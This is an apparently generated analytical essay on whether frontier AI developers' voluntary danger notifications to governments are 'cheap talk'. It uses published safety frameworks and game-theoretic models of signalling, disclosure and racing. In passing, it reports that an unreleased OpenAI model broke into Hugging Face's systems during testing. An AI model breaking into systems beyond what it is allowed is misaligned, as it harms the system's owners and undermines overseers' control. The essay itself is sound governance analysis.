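# The Argument That Danger Notifications Without Binding Government Authority Are Cheap Talk

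## What does the cheap-talk argument say about danger notifications?

The cheap-talk argument holds that when an AI company tells a government that one of its models has become dangerous, the message achieves little if the government has no legal power to act on it. "Cheap talk" here has its everyday sense of words without consequences. Game theorists use the term more narrowly, for a message that is free to send, binds nobody and can't be checked by the receiver.

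The companies concerned are frontier developers, which train AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Since September 2023, several have published safety frameworks, which set out how a developer will test for severe risks and what it will do when it finds them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write one, and four more joined later. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists twelve published frameworks in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

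Nine of those twelve contain capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that the developer defines beforehand and links to stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for instance, has a High and a Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model counts as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or can plan and carry out novel attacks on such targets from a general instruction. OpenAI says it will then halt further development until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level.

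A danger notification is a developer's message to a government that a model has crossed such a threshold, or may have, or that it has caused a serious incident. People use the word "notification" loosely for three kinds of message. A voluntary notice is one that a developer gives an agency because it promised or chose to, and no law punishes the developer for staying silent. A legally required report is one that a statute requires the developer to send to an agency. A public announcement is addressed to everyone, including governments. On 7 August 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. The cheap-talk argument is directed at voluntary notices. It fits the other two less well, because required reports are backed by law and public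 announcements can influence customers, journalists and legislators as well as officials.

### What the developers have promised

Of the large developers' own frameworks, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has the most explicit clause on telling a government. The clause applies if the company assesses that a model has reached one of its thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, and that the model "poses an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". In that case, "we aim to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities", provided that sharing it helps the safety of frontier AI. The information "may include" facts about the model, test results and plans for reducing the risk, subject to confidentiality.

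Crossing the threshold is therefore not enough to trigger the clause. If Google DeepMind judges that its safeguards have dealt with the danger, the clause does not call for a notice, and Google DeepMind makes that judgment itself. The wording has also remained noncommittal. Google DeepMind (2025) used the same phrase, "aim to share", when it announced an earlier version in February of that year.

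Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before a full rewrite, committed the company to notifying a US government entity once a model needed protections above the company's baseline standard. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, in force since 8 July, contains no promise to notify any government that a model has crossed a threshold. The changelog does not list the removal, and its entry for the February 2026 rewrite only refers readers to a separate summary.

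Anthropic now promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. If it finds that a model in internal use could pose certain risks well beyond those it has already analysed in public, it promises to publish an analysis within 30 days. Officials can read these documents like anyone else. Anthropic also says that it covers its legal duties in separate compliance papers, so the missing clause does not mean that it tells governments nothing.

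OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no clause about telling a government that a model has crossed a threshold. Under it, the company "will release information" about its test results to the public for major deployments, which leaves out a dangerous model that never ships. The Astra announcement came before any release, so OpenAI went further in August 2026 than the framework required. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its obligations under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's AI Act. In it, OpenAI commits to reporting to "appropriate authorities within the required deadlines" when an incident is reportable by law. A high score on a dangerous-capability test is not, by itself, such an incident.

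| Document | Who hears | When | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025) | A US government entity | A model needs more than baseline protections | will |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | The public; the company's board and trust | Every three to six months, and within 30 days for some internal models | will |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (2026) | Appropriate government authorities | A model reaches a threshold, the risk remains unmitigated, and sharing would help safety | aim to |
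| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | The public | Major deployments | will |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Appropriate authorities | The law makes an incident reportable | will |

None of these commitments names an agency or gives one anything to decide. The documents now in force use "will" for informing the public or for legal duties. The one voluntary promise to inform a government uses "aim to".

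### The argument, premise by premise

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. The developer itself decides whether a model has crossed a threshold.
2. The developer can change the threshold.
3. Competition rewards the developer that goes ahead.
4. The government that receives the notice has no binding authority, that is, no legal power to order the developer to delay, restrict or withdraw the model, with penalties or a court behind the order.
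5. So the notice changes little.

The frameworks largely leave the decision to the developer. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership appoints the group's members, and the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, without the group if necessary. A committee of the board can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, normally learn of the decision afterwards, but both must approve it when the case for going ahead relies heavily on comparisons with rivals' models. Google DeepMind refers to "the appropriate governance function" and acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis.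 An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, rates the latest update as an improvement overall but criticizes the framework for relying on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

Anthropic commits to an external review when a model crosses its threshold for automated AI research and the company has cut important material from the public report, but the reviewer only comments and does not decide. The premise that companies make these decisions themselves does not establish that they decide in their own favour. In the case of Astra, OpenAI's own staff ran the evaluations, drew on expert assessments and concluded in August that they could not rule out the Critical level. On 1 September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet it. Both conclusions were unwelcome news about the company's own product.

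The texts also show that a developer can move its thresholds. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes and the board approves them, in consultation with the trust. OpenAI describes its framework as a living document, and eleven days after the Astra announcement it said that it was rewriting the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's explanation that most of the text dates from December 2023 and no longer fits the systems it is building. (Hugging Face hosts AI models for others to download; an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into its systems during testing.) OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, so the rewrite may not be as bad as it looks. A threshold written before anyone has seen the capability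 may simply be a poor one. The important questions are whether the changes loosen or tighten the thresholds and whether they come just as a model reaches one. The evidence for both is in the developers' successive versions and changelogs.

The developers' own policies support the critics' point about competition. Under its old policy, Anthropic promised to bring its own risks down to an acceptable level whatever others did. It has dropped that promise, arguing that if one company paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It adds that this has not yet happened, and it also promises to delay if it has a clear lead and cannot yet argue strongly that it has contained the risk. OpenAI allows itself to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protection, provided that it says so publicly, stays more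 protective than the rival and does not meaningfully add to the overall risk. Google DeepMind considers what other public models can already do when it assesses the risk of a release. These clauses show that the companies expect pressure from rivals, but not how often they give in to it. Economic models of technology races and the record of earlier voluntary commitments are better evidence on that point.

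The premise about government authority depends on the law of a particular country at a particular time, not on the contents of a safety framework. A reporting law may require a developer to give an agency information without giving the agency any power to act on it. But an agency with no AI-specific statute may be able to use a law written for another purpose. The relevant evidence is the text of the reporting statutes and what officials did, or failed to do, after developers raised the alarm in 2026.

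The first three premises describe a different fault from the fourth, though writers often confuse the two. If the developer makes the decision, can change the threshold, and gains by going ahead, officials may have no reason to believe what it tells them. If officials lack binding authority, they cannot act on a notification even if they believe it. The faults also need different remedies, since independent testing would make a notification more believable without giving the government any new power, and the power to stop models would not help an agency that is never told about the dangerous one.

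The first fault, the developer's discretion, gives more reason to doubt a developer's silence than its warnings, a difference the slogan "cheap talk" obscures. A company with a commercial reason to go ahead has little to gain by exaggerating its model's danger to a regulator, unless it wants the attention. It has more to gain by finding that the model falls just short of the threshold.

The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption that a notice matters only if it changes what the developer does next. Someone who rejects this assumption can accept all four premises and still want the notice. When OpenAI announced its findings about Astra, it said it would work with government agencies to test the model. Agencies can do this by agreement, and they need no authority over OpenAI to warn hospitals and banks to repair their software.

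### Who holds which position

The argument is older than the current frameworks. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues, 2023) called for three separate building blocks: a process for setting standards, registration and reporting requirements so that officials could see what developers were doing, and mechanisms to make developers comply. The options for compliance included enforcement powers for a supervisory authority and licences for frontier models. The paper described industry self-regulation as an important first step, but not enough. This position is milder than the cheap-talk argument because it treats reporting as a valuable part of a larger structure.

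Anthropic, itself an AI developer, comes close to the same view. It writes that its safety recommendations would probably be best put into practice by having third parties govern all relevant frontier developers. These third parties would decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and which arguments are adequate, so they could reject an argument as well as receive notices. Theo Bearman, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy who used to work on AI regulation in the British government, has pressed for "meaningful regulation of frontier models". Common Dreams quotes him calling an incident at OpenAI "a quintessential warning shot" and asking what more evidence anyone needs. He objects that the rules are still missing despite the warnings. He does not call the warnings worthless, and without them there would be less evidence to support a call for regulation.

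On the other side, OpenAI said it published the Astra finding for transparency, because the public and the safety and security communities ought to know about a possible shift in capabilities. By this reasoning, the information is worth having whatever any government can do with it. OpenAI also says in a policy statement that it will build voluntary industry standards "with or without government support", though the same list includes international work on determining when development should slow or stop. Google DeepMind's clause reflects a similar idea, since the company offers information where this would help safety and asks for no decision in return.

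GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research organisation, gives another reason to value voluntary practice. It points out that safety frameworks became a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. On this view, a promise that nobody can enforce today may later supply the wording of a binding law. But the history of Anthropic's own notification clause shows that a company can also delete a voluntary promise before any legislature has copied it.

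## When does a message that costs nothing change anything?

A message that costs nothing can change what its receiver does only if the receiver has some reason to believe it and more than one action to choose from. Game theorists have mostly studied the first condition, but the second also follows from their standard model, because a receiver with only one available action will take it whatever the message is.

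### Crawford and Sobel's model

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, described a game in which a sender privately learns a number, t, and sends a message to a receiver, who then chooses an action, a. Every possible message is free. Both players care how well the action fits t, but their ideal actions differ by an amount b, the bias, which is known to both. The sender can't commit to telling the truth, nor the receiver to a particular response.

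To apply Crawford and Sobel's general model to danger notifications, let t be the danger of a new AI model, from 0 for harmless to 1 for the worst case, and let a be the strictness of the government's intervention on the same scale. The government wants a to equal t. The developer also wants stricter intervention for a more dangerous model, but always somewhat less than the government does, so it wants a to equal t − b, where b is positive.

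Exact honesty can't last between the developer and the government. If the government believed whatever figure it heard, a developer with a danger of 0.60 and a bias of 0.05 would report 0.55. The government would learn to add 0.05, the developer would start subtracting 0.10, and the figures would soon mean nothing. Talk can still be informative if the messages are imprecise, as Farrell and Rabin (1996) explain in *Cheap Talk*, a survey of the field. If the government distinguishes only a few broad messages, the smallest available lie may be bigger than the one the developer wants to tell.

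Crawford and Sobel showed that in every equilibrium of their game, the sender divides the scale into ranges and reveals only which range t falls in. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither side wants to change, given the other's. They also showed that, under some further assumptions, the receiver does better as the two sides' preferences move closer together. In a corrigendum to the paper, Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the proof that these equilibria exist. The theorem was correct, and they supplied a sound proof.

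### A worked example

Suppose the government at first thinks every level of danger equally likely. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual intervention and its own ideal, so the government loses (a − t)² and the developer loses (a − t + b)². If the government knows only that t lies in a certain range, its best choice is the midpoint. Let b be 1/20.

The government can't choose the cut-offs between the ranges freely, because a developer exactly at a cut-off has to be indifferent between the two neighbouring messages. Otherwise, developers just to one side of it would switch. Wolitzky (2024) derives the cut-offs from this condition in *Lecture 4* of an MIT game theory course. In this example, each range must be 4b, or 0.2, shorter than the one below it. With three ranges, the lowest of length x, x + (x − 0.2) + (x − 0.4) = 1, so x is about 0.53. With four ranges, the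 top one would have a negative length, so at most three messages can be credible.

| Actual danger | Message, in effect | Government's response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.53 | Low or moderate | 0.27 |
| 0.53 to 0.87 | High | 0.70 |
| 0.87 to 1 | Extreme | 0.93 |

A developer whose model has a danger of 0.60 would like a response of 0.55, but the three available messages bring responses of 0.27, 0.70 and 0.93. It sends the middle message, which is true, because 0.70 is the closest to what it wants. It would still like to understate the danger a little, but the only lower message would bring a response of 0.27, far weaker than it thinks right.

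These three vague messages cut the government's average loss by about four-fifths. Without them, the government would choose 0.5 every time, and its average loss would be 1/12, or about 0.083. With them, its average loss is about 0.016. The average loss for the developer falls by the same amount, so the developer also benefits from being believable.

The ranges also differ in size, with the reassuring message covering more than half the scale and the gravest warning covering the top 13 per cent. A developer that tends to understate danger can therefore be precise about bad news but only vague about good news. Wolitzky describes the reverse case, saying it seems natural that senders who tend to exaggerate can credibly "confess" to having the lowest value.

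Fewer messages can be credible as the bias, b, grows. Three are possible only if b is below 1/12, and two only if it is below 1/4. When b is 1/4 or more, the only equilibrium is what game theorists call babbling, in which the developer's messages are unrelated to the danger and the government ignores them.

Babbling is also an equilibrium at every other value of b, since a sender gains nothing by choosing words carefully for a listener who ignores them. Farrell and Rabin consider it absurd when the two sides share a language and the sender has no reason to lie. Wolitzky also describes later work by Chen, Kartik and Sobel that gives some formal support to expecting the most informative equilibrium. In a case like this one, a slight aversion to lying among senders is enough to support that expectation, provided that a higher t never leads to a lower message or a weaker response.

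The cheap-talk model applies directly to capability thresholds. Suppose a safety framework has a single threshold at 0.5, and the government responds with 0.25 to models below it and 0.75 to models above it. A developer whose model scores 0.52 wants a response of 0.47. That is closer to 0.25 than to 0.75, so the developer reports that the model fell just short. Once the government expects this, it adjusts its responses, and the effective cut-off settles at 0.6 despite the written threshold. Coarse categories help if danger comes in widely separated steps. Wolitzky shows that full honesty is then possible when the bias is small, because the sender can't shade the report "just a bit". But an AI model's abilities can fall just above or just below a threshold, which leaves room for shading.

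The weak point in this analysis is b, which nobody has measured for any AI developer and which may be the wrong way to describe the conflict. A developer that wants as little intervention as possible, however dangerous its model, cannot credibly report that danger on a single scale, but it may still be able to make credible comparisons. Wolitzky gives the example, from Chakraborty and Harbaugh, of a seller with two goods who cares only about making a sale. The seller can credibly say which good is better, which raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, a developer that cares only about the total amount of scrutiny could credibly tell an agency whether to look harder at its model's cyber abilities or its biological ones. Wolitzky warns that it is unclear whether such equilibria would survive small changes in what the sender wants.

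### A government that can do nothing

If the government does nothing (a = 0) whatever the developer tells it, the developer's loss is (t − b)² whether it lies or tells the exact truth. So the developer may as well be honest, and the government may as well believe it. But the government's loss is t², which averages 1/3, the same as if the developer had stayed silent.

Here a developer loses nothing by being honest, but its honesty doesn't help the government. That honesty is also fragile, since a slight fear of lawsuits is enough to keep an indifferent developer silent, while a slight taste for candour or publicity would make it speak.

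People who complain that danger notifications are cheap talk usually have this powerless receiver in mind. The technical theory, however, is mainly about a sender so biased that its messages carry no information, even to a government with full power to act.

When the government has the power to act, the developer's message can affect what it does, so the developer has a reason to shade it. If b is 1/20, the government hears one of three broad messages instead of the exact figure that a powerless agency could have heard. If b is 1/4 or more, it learns nothing from the message. Hospitals and software companies that could have used the exact figure no longer get it either.

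The power to act may still be worth having. In the example, a government that can act but learns nothing has an average loss of 0.083, against 0.333 for one that learns everything but can't act. This comparison assumes that a developer left to itself takes no precautions. If it instead restrains itself exactly as far as it would want the government to restrain it, then a equals t − b and the government's loss is b². When b is 1/20, that loss is 0.0025, which is lower than the government achieves by acting on its three messages. In this model, self-restraint serves the government better than intervention until b reaches about 0.29, by which point cheap talk no longer conveys anything. The assumption of self-restraint is generous, since a developer with rivals may want stricter limits on everyone than it will accept alone. Even so, the calculation raises difficulties for both sides of the debate.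 The case for binding authority is strongest where developers' interests are furthest from the public's, but a government can't rely on what developers tell it in those cases.

Most agencies have some power to intervene, but not unlimited power. An agency might be able to warn hospitals and test models by agreement, but not go beyond 0.3 on the scale of intervention. With b still at 1/20, a developer's message can move the agency's response between about 0.13 and 0.3, and the cut-off between the two responses lies at a danger of about 0.27. Every message that puts the danger above 0.3 brings the same response, so the agency can use a notice to tell a mild danger from a serious one, but it can't respond more strongly to a catastrophic danger than to a serious one.

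### Why would the developer want officials to think that?

Farrell and Rabin argue that a message can matter even though it has no direct effect on anyone's payoff, because people respond to it and their responses do affect payoffs. They suggest that a listener start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want to be believed. A message is "self-signaling" if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when it is true and not when it is false.

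In one example, a worker, Sally, knows her own ability, and an employer, Rayco, has a demanding job and an undemanding one. If Sally would be miserable in a job that didn't match her ability, she tells Rayco how able she is and Rayco believes her. If the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, Rayco learns nothing from her claim to high ability. Rayco would believe her if she admitted to low ability, but she has no reason to do so.

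A developer's claim that its model is safe is like Sally's claim to high ability whenever the developer of a dangerous model would also want officials to believe it. A claim that the model is dangerous is more like her admission of low ability, so a developer's warnings are more credible than its silence. Warnings are less credible when the danger is also a selling point. A model that can break into well-defended systems can also help customers find weaknesses in their own, so a warning to an agency with no powers may work as free advertising. Faking the same warning is riskier if the agency could respond by blocking the model.

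Developers often attach a promise to a warning, for instance to hold the model back until it has better safeguards. Farrell and Rabin's further test for a statement of intent is whether it is "self-committing", meaning that being believed gives the speaker a reason to carry it out. Two friends' agreement to meet at a restaurant passes, since each wants to be where the other is. A promise to work hard on a joint project fails if the speaker would gain by slacking whatever the partner does. An official's belief in a developer's promise to wait does not make waiting more profitable, so the developer needs some other reason to keep that promise.

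### Evidence that the government can check

The discussion so far has assumed that the developer is free to lie. It isn't if it gives officials test records they can check or lets them repeat the tests. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces the study of this situation, in which a sender can withhold information but can't falsify it, to 1981 papers by Grossman and by Milgrom.

Their main result is that silence tends to break down, which economists call unravelling. *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford teaching slides by Smith, illustrates this with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only those with 3.8 or more show their grades, an employer will assume that a silent student has the average of the rest, which is 2.9. Everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 then does better by showing their grades too. Once they do, the average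 of the silent students falls to 2.45, and those above that have a reason to disclose. This continues until only the very worst students have nothing to gain from disclosure. If AI developers behaved the same way, those with the safest models would disclose first, and eventually people would assume that any developer still silent had an extremely dangerous model.

Unravelling depends on receivers treating silent senders worse. In Smith's financial models, investors pay less for the shares of a silent firm. A government that can't respond to a danger notification can't respond to the lack of one either, so it puts no pressure on senders to disclose. Customers, insurers and investors might provide some pressure, if the evidence is public and they care about the danger. Penalties for concealment can also discourage silence.

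The process also breaks down when the receiver can't tell whether the sender has any evidence. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that would move their firm's share price without affecting its future earnings. One answer, in Smith's account, is that investors can't distinguish a manager who is hiding bad news from one who has no news. Managers with no news can't prove that they have none, so managers with bad news can stay silent without giving it away.

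Even a small doubt about whether a developer has test results has a large effect. Let q be the chance that a developer has no results, and let danger again be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Developers with results publish them if the danger is below some level D and otherwise stay silent. D must equal the average danger among all silent developers, so q(D − ½) = (1 − q)(1 − D)²/2. If one developer in ten has no results, D is about 0.76. Developers that know their models are more dangerous than that stay silent, and the government can do no better than to treat every silent developer's model as if its danger were 0.76. If half of developers have no results, D falls to about 0.59. A government can therefore learn something merely by making sure that tests took place, because silence is stronger evidence of danger when the developer is more likely to have results.

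A cost of disclosure has a similar effect. Smith describes models by Jovanovic and Verrecchia in which publishing costs the firm something, so firms stay silent unless their news is good enough to cover the cost. AI developers face such costs. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that only four of thirteen companies both tested their models for risks before release and reported the results at release, and that outsiders could reproduce only IBM's risk evaluation. It noted that companies often publish results on capabilities because these help sell the product, whereas reporting risks could bring lawsuits from people harmed by them. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) had the same worry. Some proposed safe harbours to protect those who disclose a risk before they have a remedy for it. They also feared that too much detail could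 help someone misuse a model, so they favoured giving it only to trusted technical bodies.

On these figures, unravelling had not happened among AI companies by the end of 2025. But the theory can also be too pessimistic. Smith points out that managers disclose bad news more often than models of voluntary disclosure can explain. They may want a reputation for being forthcoming, or fear a lawsuit if the news comes out late. OpenAI's admission in August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra would be hard to explain if developers published only what made their models look safe.

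Whether a danger notification counts as checkable evidence depends on what the developer puts in it, and a notice that contains only the company's conclusion is still cheap talk. Google DeepMind's clause on informing governments would let the company share enough information for officials to check a good deal, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) observed that the content remains at the company's discretion.

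### Messages that cost something

A sender without checkable evidence can still make its message credible by making it costly. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies this idea to AI. It defines costly signals as statements or actions that will hurt the sender politically, reputationally or financially if it backs down. It lists four ways to make a signal costly. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) had already distinguished these by when the sender bears the cost and whether the cost depends on what happens later. The last column of the table shows how a developer might use each one.

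| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Does the cost depend on later events? | Possible use in a danger notification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays if it backs down | A public promise to hold the model until outside testers are satisfied |
| Sunk costs | At once | No | Paying for outside tests before sending the notice |
| Instalment costs | Later | No | Paying for continuing inspections over a fixed period |
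| Reducible costs | At once | Yes, the sender recovers them if it keeps its word | A deposit that the developer gets back if it holds the model as promised |

A developer pays nothing to send an agency a confidential notice, and no wider audience will notice if the company later goes back on it. The easiest improvement is to publish the notice together with a promise, which constrains the developer somewhat. OpenAI's published commitment to halt development at the Critical level is an example. But the promise constrains the company little if customers, staff and investors would forgive it for breaking the promise, or if it can rewrite the promise first.

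Quek's experiments suggest that small costs do little to make a threat believable unless the sender can recover them. He asked 1,707 American adults about an imaginary country that threatens war over territory, and varied the kind and size of the cost that the country attached to its threat. A high cost of any kind made people more inclined to believe the threat. A low cost did so only if it was reducible, meaning that the country got its money back by carrying out the threat. The scenario was deliberately bare, so the result may not carry over to officials judging a company they know, but it does suggest that refundable deposits deserve more attention than they get.

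A state that wants to show resolve can burn money or expose itself to punishment by an audience if it backs down. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026) compares the two and finds that audience punishment works better if it can be large enough, and that burning money works better otherwise. If the same holds for developers, a company whose customers would barely react to a broken promise would do better to spend money up front than to rely on its reputation.

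Holding back a finished model is the signal for which developers have sacrificed the most. Anthropic had a version of Claude before OpenAI released ChatGPT but chose not to release it. CSET treated that delay as an instalment cost. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* reports that chief executive Dario Amodei said the company lost the lead in consumer AI because of the decision. In April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it judged too capable at cyberattacks for general release. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes how Anthropic gave access only to selected technology partners so that defenders could prepare. The delay of OpenAI's Astra may belong in the same category.

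Outsiders find it hard to judge how much such a delay costs. Withholding a weak model costs little because it would have earned little, so a company might do it and exaggerate the danger for publicity. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* also cautions that companies may think about these costs differently from governments. A costly signal is also better evidence of intentions than of facts. A developer that gives up revenue shows that it takes the danger seriously, but it may have measured the danger badly. Officials who want to know how dangerous the model is still need test results they can check.

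Making a warning costly to send does not give a government the power to act on it. But if a developer delays the release of a dangerous model, the delay protects people for as long as it lasts, whether or not officials believe the warning. The developer might still end the delay early. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which is about how the United States could reassure its adversaries if AI gave it a decisive advantage, distinguishes costly signals from "foreclosure guarantees", actions that make a promise difficult or impossible to break later. A developer could make a similar guarantee by giving an independent body control over the model's release. That body could then block the release even though no law had given the government the power to do so.

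## What does competition do to promises nobody enforces?

Competition gives developers a reason to break a promise that nobody enforces, since a developer that keeps it may fall behind one that doesn't. In a game with two developers, both can end up releasing dangerous models even though both would be better off if neither did.

### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers, A and B, have each found a dangerous capability in a new model. Each decides whether to hold its model back or release it, without knowing what the other will do. The payoffs below, with A's first, cover everything the developers care about, including profit and any reluctance to cause harm.

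| | B holds | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A holds | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A releases | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds, A gets 5 by releasing and 3 by holding. If B releases, A gets 1 by releasing and 0 by holding. Releasing is better for A in both cases, and B is in the same position, so both release and get 1 each. If both had held, each would have got 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a term that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) also applies to the companies' situation.

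If both developers notify a government that has no power over them, the payoffs in the table don't change, so both still release. This is true whether or not officials believe the notices or have checked them. A promise to hold doesn't help either, because a developer that trusts its rival's promise gains 2 by breaking its own.

A penalty of size s for releasing does change the payoffs. Releasing against a rival that holds now yields 5 − s, which is worse than the 3 from holding if s is above 2. Releasing against a rival that releases yields 1 − s, which is worse than the 0 from holding if s is above 1. A penalty above 2 makes holding the better choice whatever the rival does. With a penalty between 1 and 2, each developer wants to do the opposite of the other, so if neither randomises, the stable outcomes are those in which one releases and the other holds.

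The penalty must also be likely and apply to both developers. If the government punishes only half of all releases, the penalty must be above 4 to have the same effect. If the law applies to A but not B, A holds and gets 0 while B releases and gets 5. The public then faces one dangerous model instead of two.

Besides the made-up numbers, the result assumes that the developers choose only once, that nobody but the powerless government reacts to the notice, and that neither developer fears a disaster enough to change how it ranks the outcomes. The table also leaves out everyone else, including the hospitals that an agency could warn. The game therefore supports the claim that a notice to a powerless government doesn't restrain developers, but not the broader claim that such a notice is useless.

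### When holding back pays without a penalty

If the same two developers face this choice repeatedly, each can hold until the other releases, then release in every later round. Holding brings 3 in every round, while releasing first brings 5 once and 1 from then on. If each round is worth a fraction δ of the one before, releasing first is no better than holding when δ is at least ½. The arrangement is harder to sustain if cheating takes time to discover. A developer that can release for two rounds before its rival notices gets 5 twice, which raises the minimum δ to 0.71. With three undetected rounds, the minimum is 0.79. If one release could settle the race for good, there would be no later rounds in which to retaliate.

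Reputation can replace a penalty if customers, staff and investors know about a developer's promise and would make the developer lose more than 2 for breaking it.

Fear of a shared disaster changes the game in another way. Suppose a release by either developer exposes both to an expected loss of 2.5, and a second release adds nothing to that loss. A developer whose rival holds now gets 3 by holding and 2.5 by releasing, so it holds. But if its rival releases, it gets −2.5 by holding and −1.5 by releasing, so it releases too. Both outcomes are stable, and a developer will hold only if it thinks its rival is at least two-thirds likely to hold.

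Promises are more useful here than in the original game, because a developer that expects its rival to keep an agreement has a reason to keep it too. But they are still weak evidence of anyone's plans. A developer that intends to release would make the same promise, because it gets 2.5 if its rival holds back and −1.5 if its rival doesn't. Each developer therefore needs evidence of what the other is doing.

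Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, found a similar pattern in a much richer model. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady pace. Once the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety, both firms run a risk of a disaster that would end their profits permanently. Whether they race or "pace", meaning that they advance no faster than safety does, depends on how large that risk is:

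- Below (1 − g)(α − β), they race.
- Between that level and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium but unconditional racing is not.

Here g is the speed of safety research as a share of the maximum speed of development, α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two cut-offs are 0.5 and 1. If safety research speeds up to g = 0.9, the cut-offs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because a firm then gains less by racing instead of pacing.

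Fudenberg and Koh's firms can therefore restrain themselves without a government, but they count only their own lost profits as the cost of disaster. The public may find a risk intolerable long before the firms do. In Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), firms above a critical market size race towards artificial general intelligence even though reaching it has a negative expected value for them. Competition can also slow firms down. In Choi, Jeon and Menicucci's *AI Safety and Competition* (2026), firms may release early to gain the advantage of being first, or wait to learn from their rivals' experiments.

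Fudenberg and Koh also looked at firms that can't see each other's unreleased models. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing may then survive only if rivals discover cheating soon enough, since a longer delay gives the cheating firm a bigger lead. They suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, perhaps through an outside evaluator working inside the company.

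### When more information means more danger

An older, simpler model, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), supports the opposite conclusion. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

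A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. The number e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues worked out how much safety the teams choose, up to the maximum of 1, under three assumptions about what they know:

- If no team knows any capability, even its own, each chooses μ/(en).
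- If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses x/(en − e + 1).
- If every team knows every capability, the leader chooses Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team.

The table gives the chance of disaster that follows from their formulas when μ = 2.

| | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
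| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Less enmity between teams always lowers the risk, and more teams usually raise it. The exception is when teams know only their own capabilities and capability matters much more than risk-taking, because adding teams then makes a weak, reckless one less likely to win.

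In every row, disaster is least likely when teams have no information about capabilities, including their own. A team that knows it is weak cuts its precautions to stay in the race, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its own to stay in front. Full information is sometimes safer than private information. With two teams and both μ and e at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67 per cent if everyone's capability is known, 78 per cent if each team knows only its own, and 50 per cent with no information.

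The information in Armstrong and colleagues' model concerns capability, which danger notifications often reveal too. If a developer publicly announces that its AI can break into well-defended systems, rivals learn how far the developer has got, but they don't learn this from a confidential notice to an agency unless it leaks. The model's finding is therefore an argument against telling rivals, and a much weaker one against telling a government.

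The older model's result also conflicts less with Fudenberg and Koh's than it first seems. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can see a rival speed up and respond by racing, so visibility protects an arrangement that already benefits both. The teams in the older model choose once and have no arrangement to protect, so with visibility they only learn how close the race is. Whether developers should tell each other more depends partly on whether they have agreed on any restraint that the information would help them monitor.

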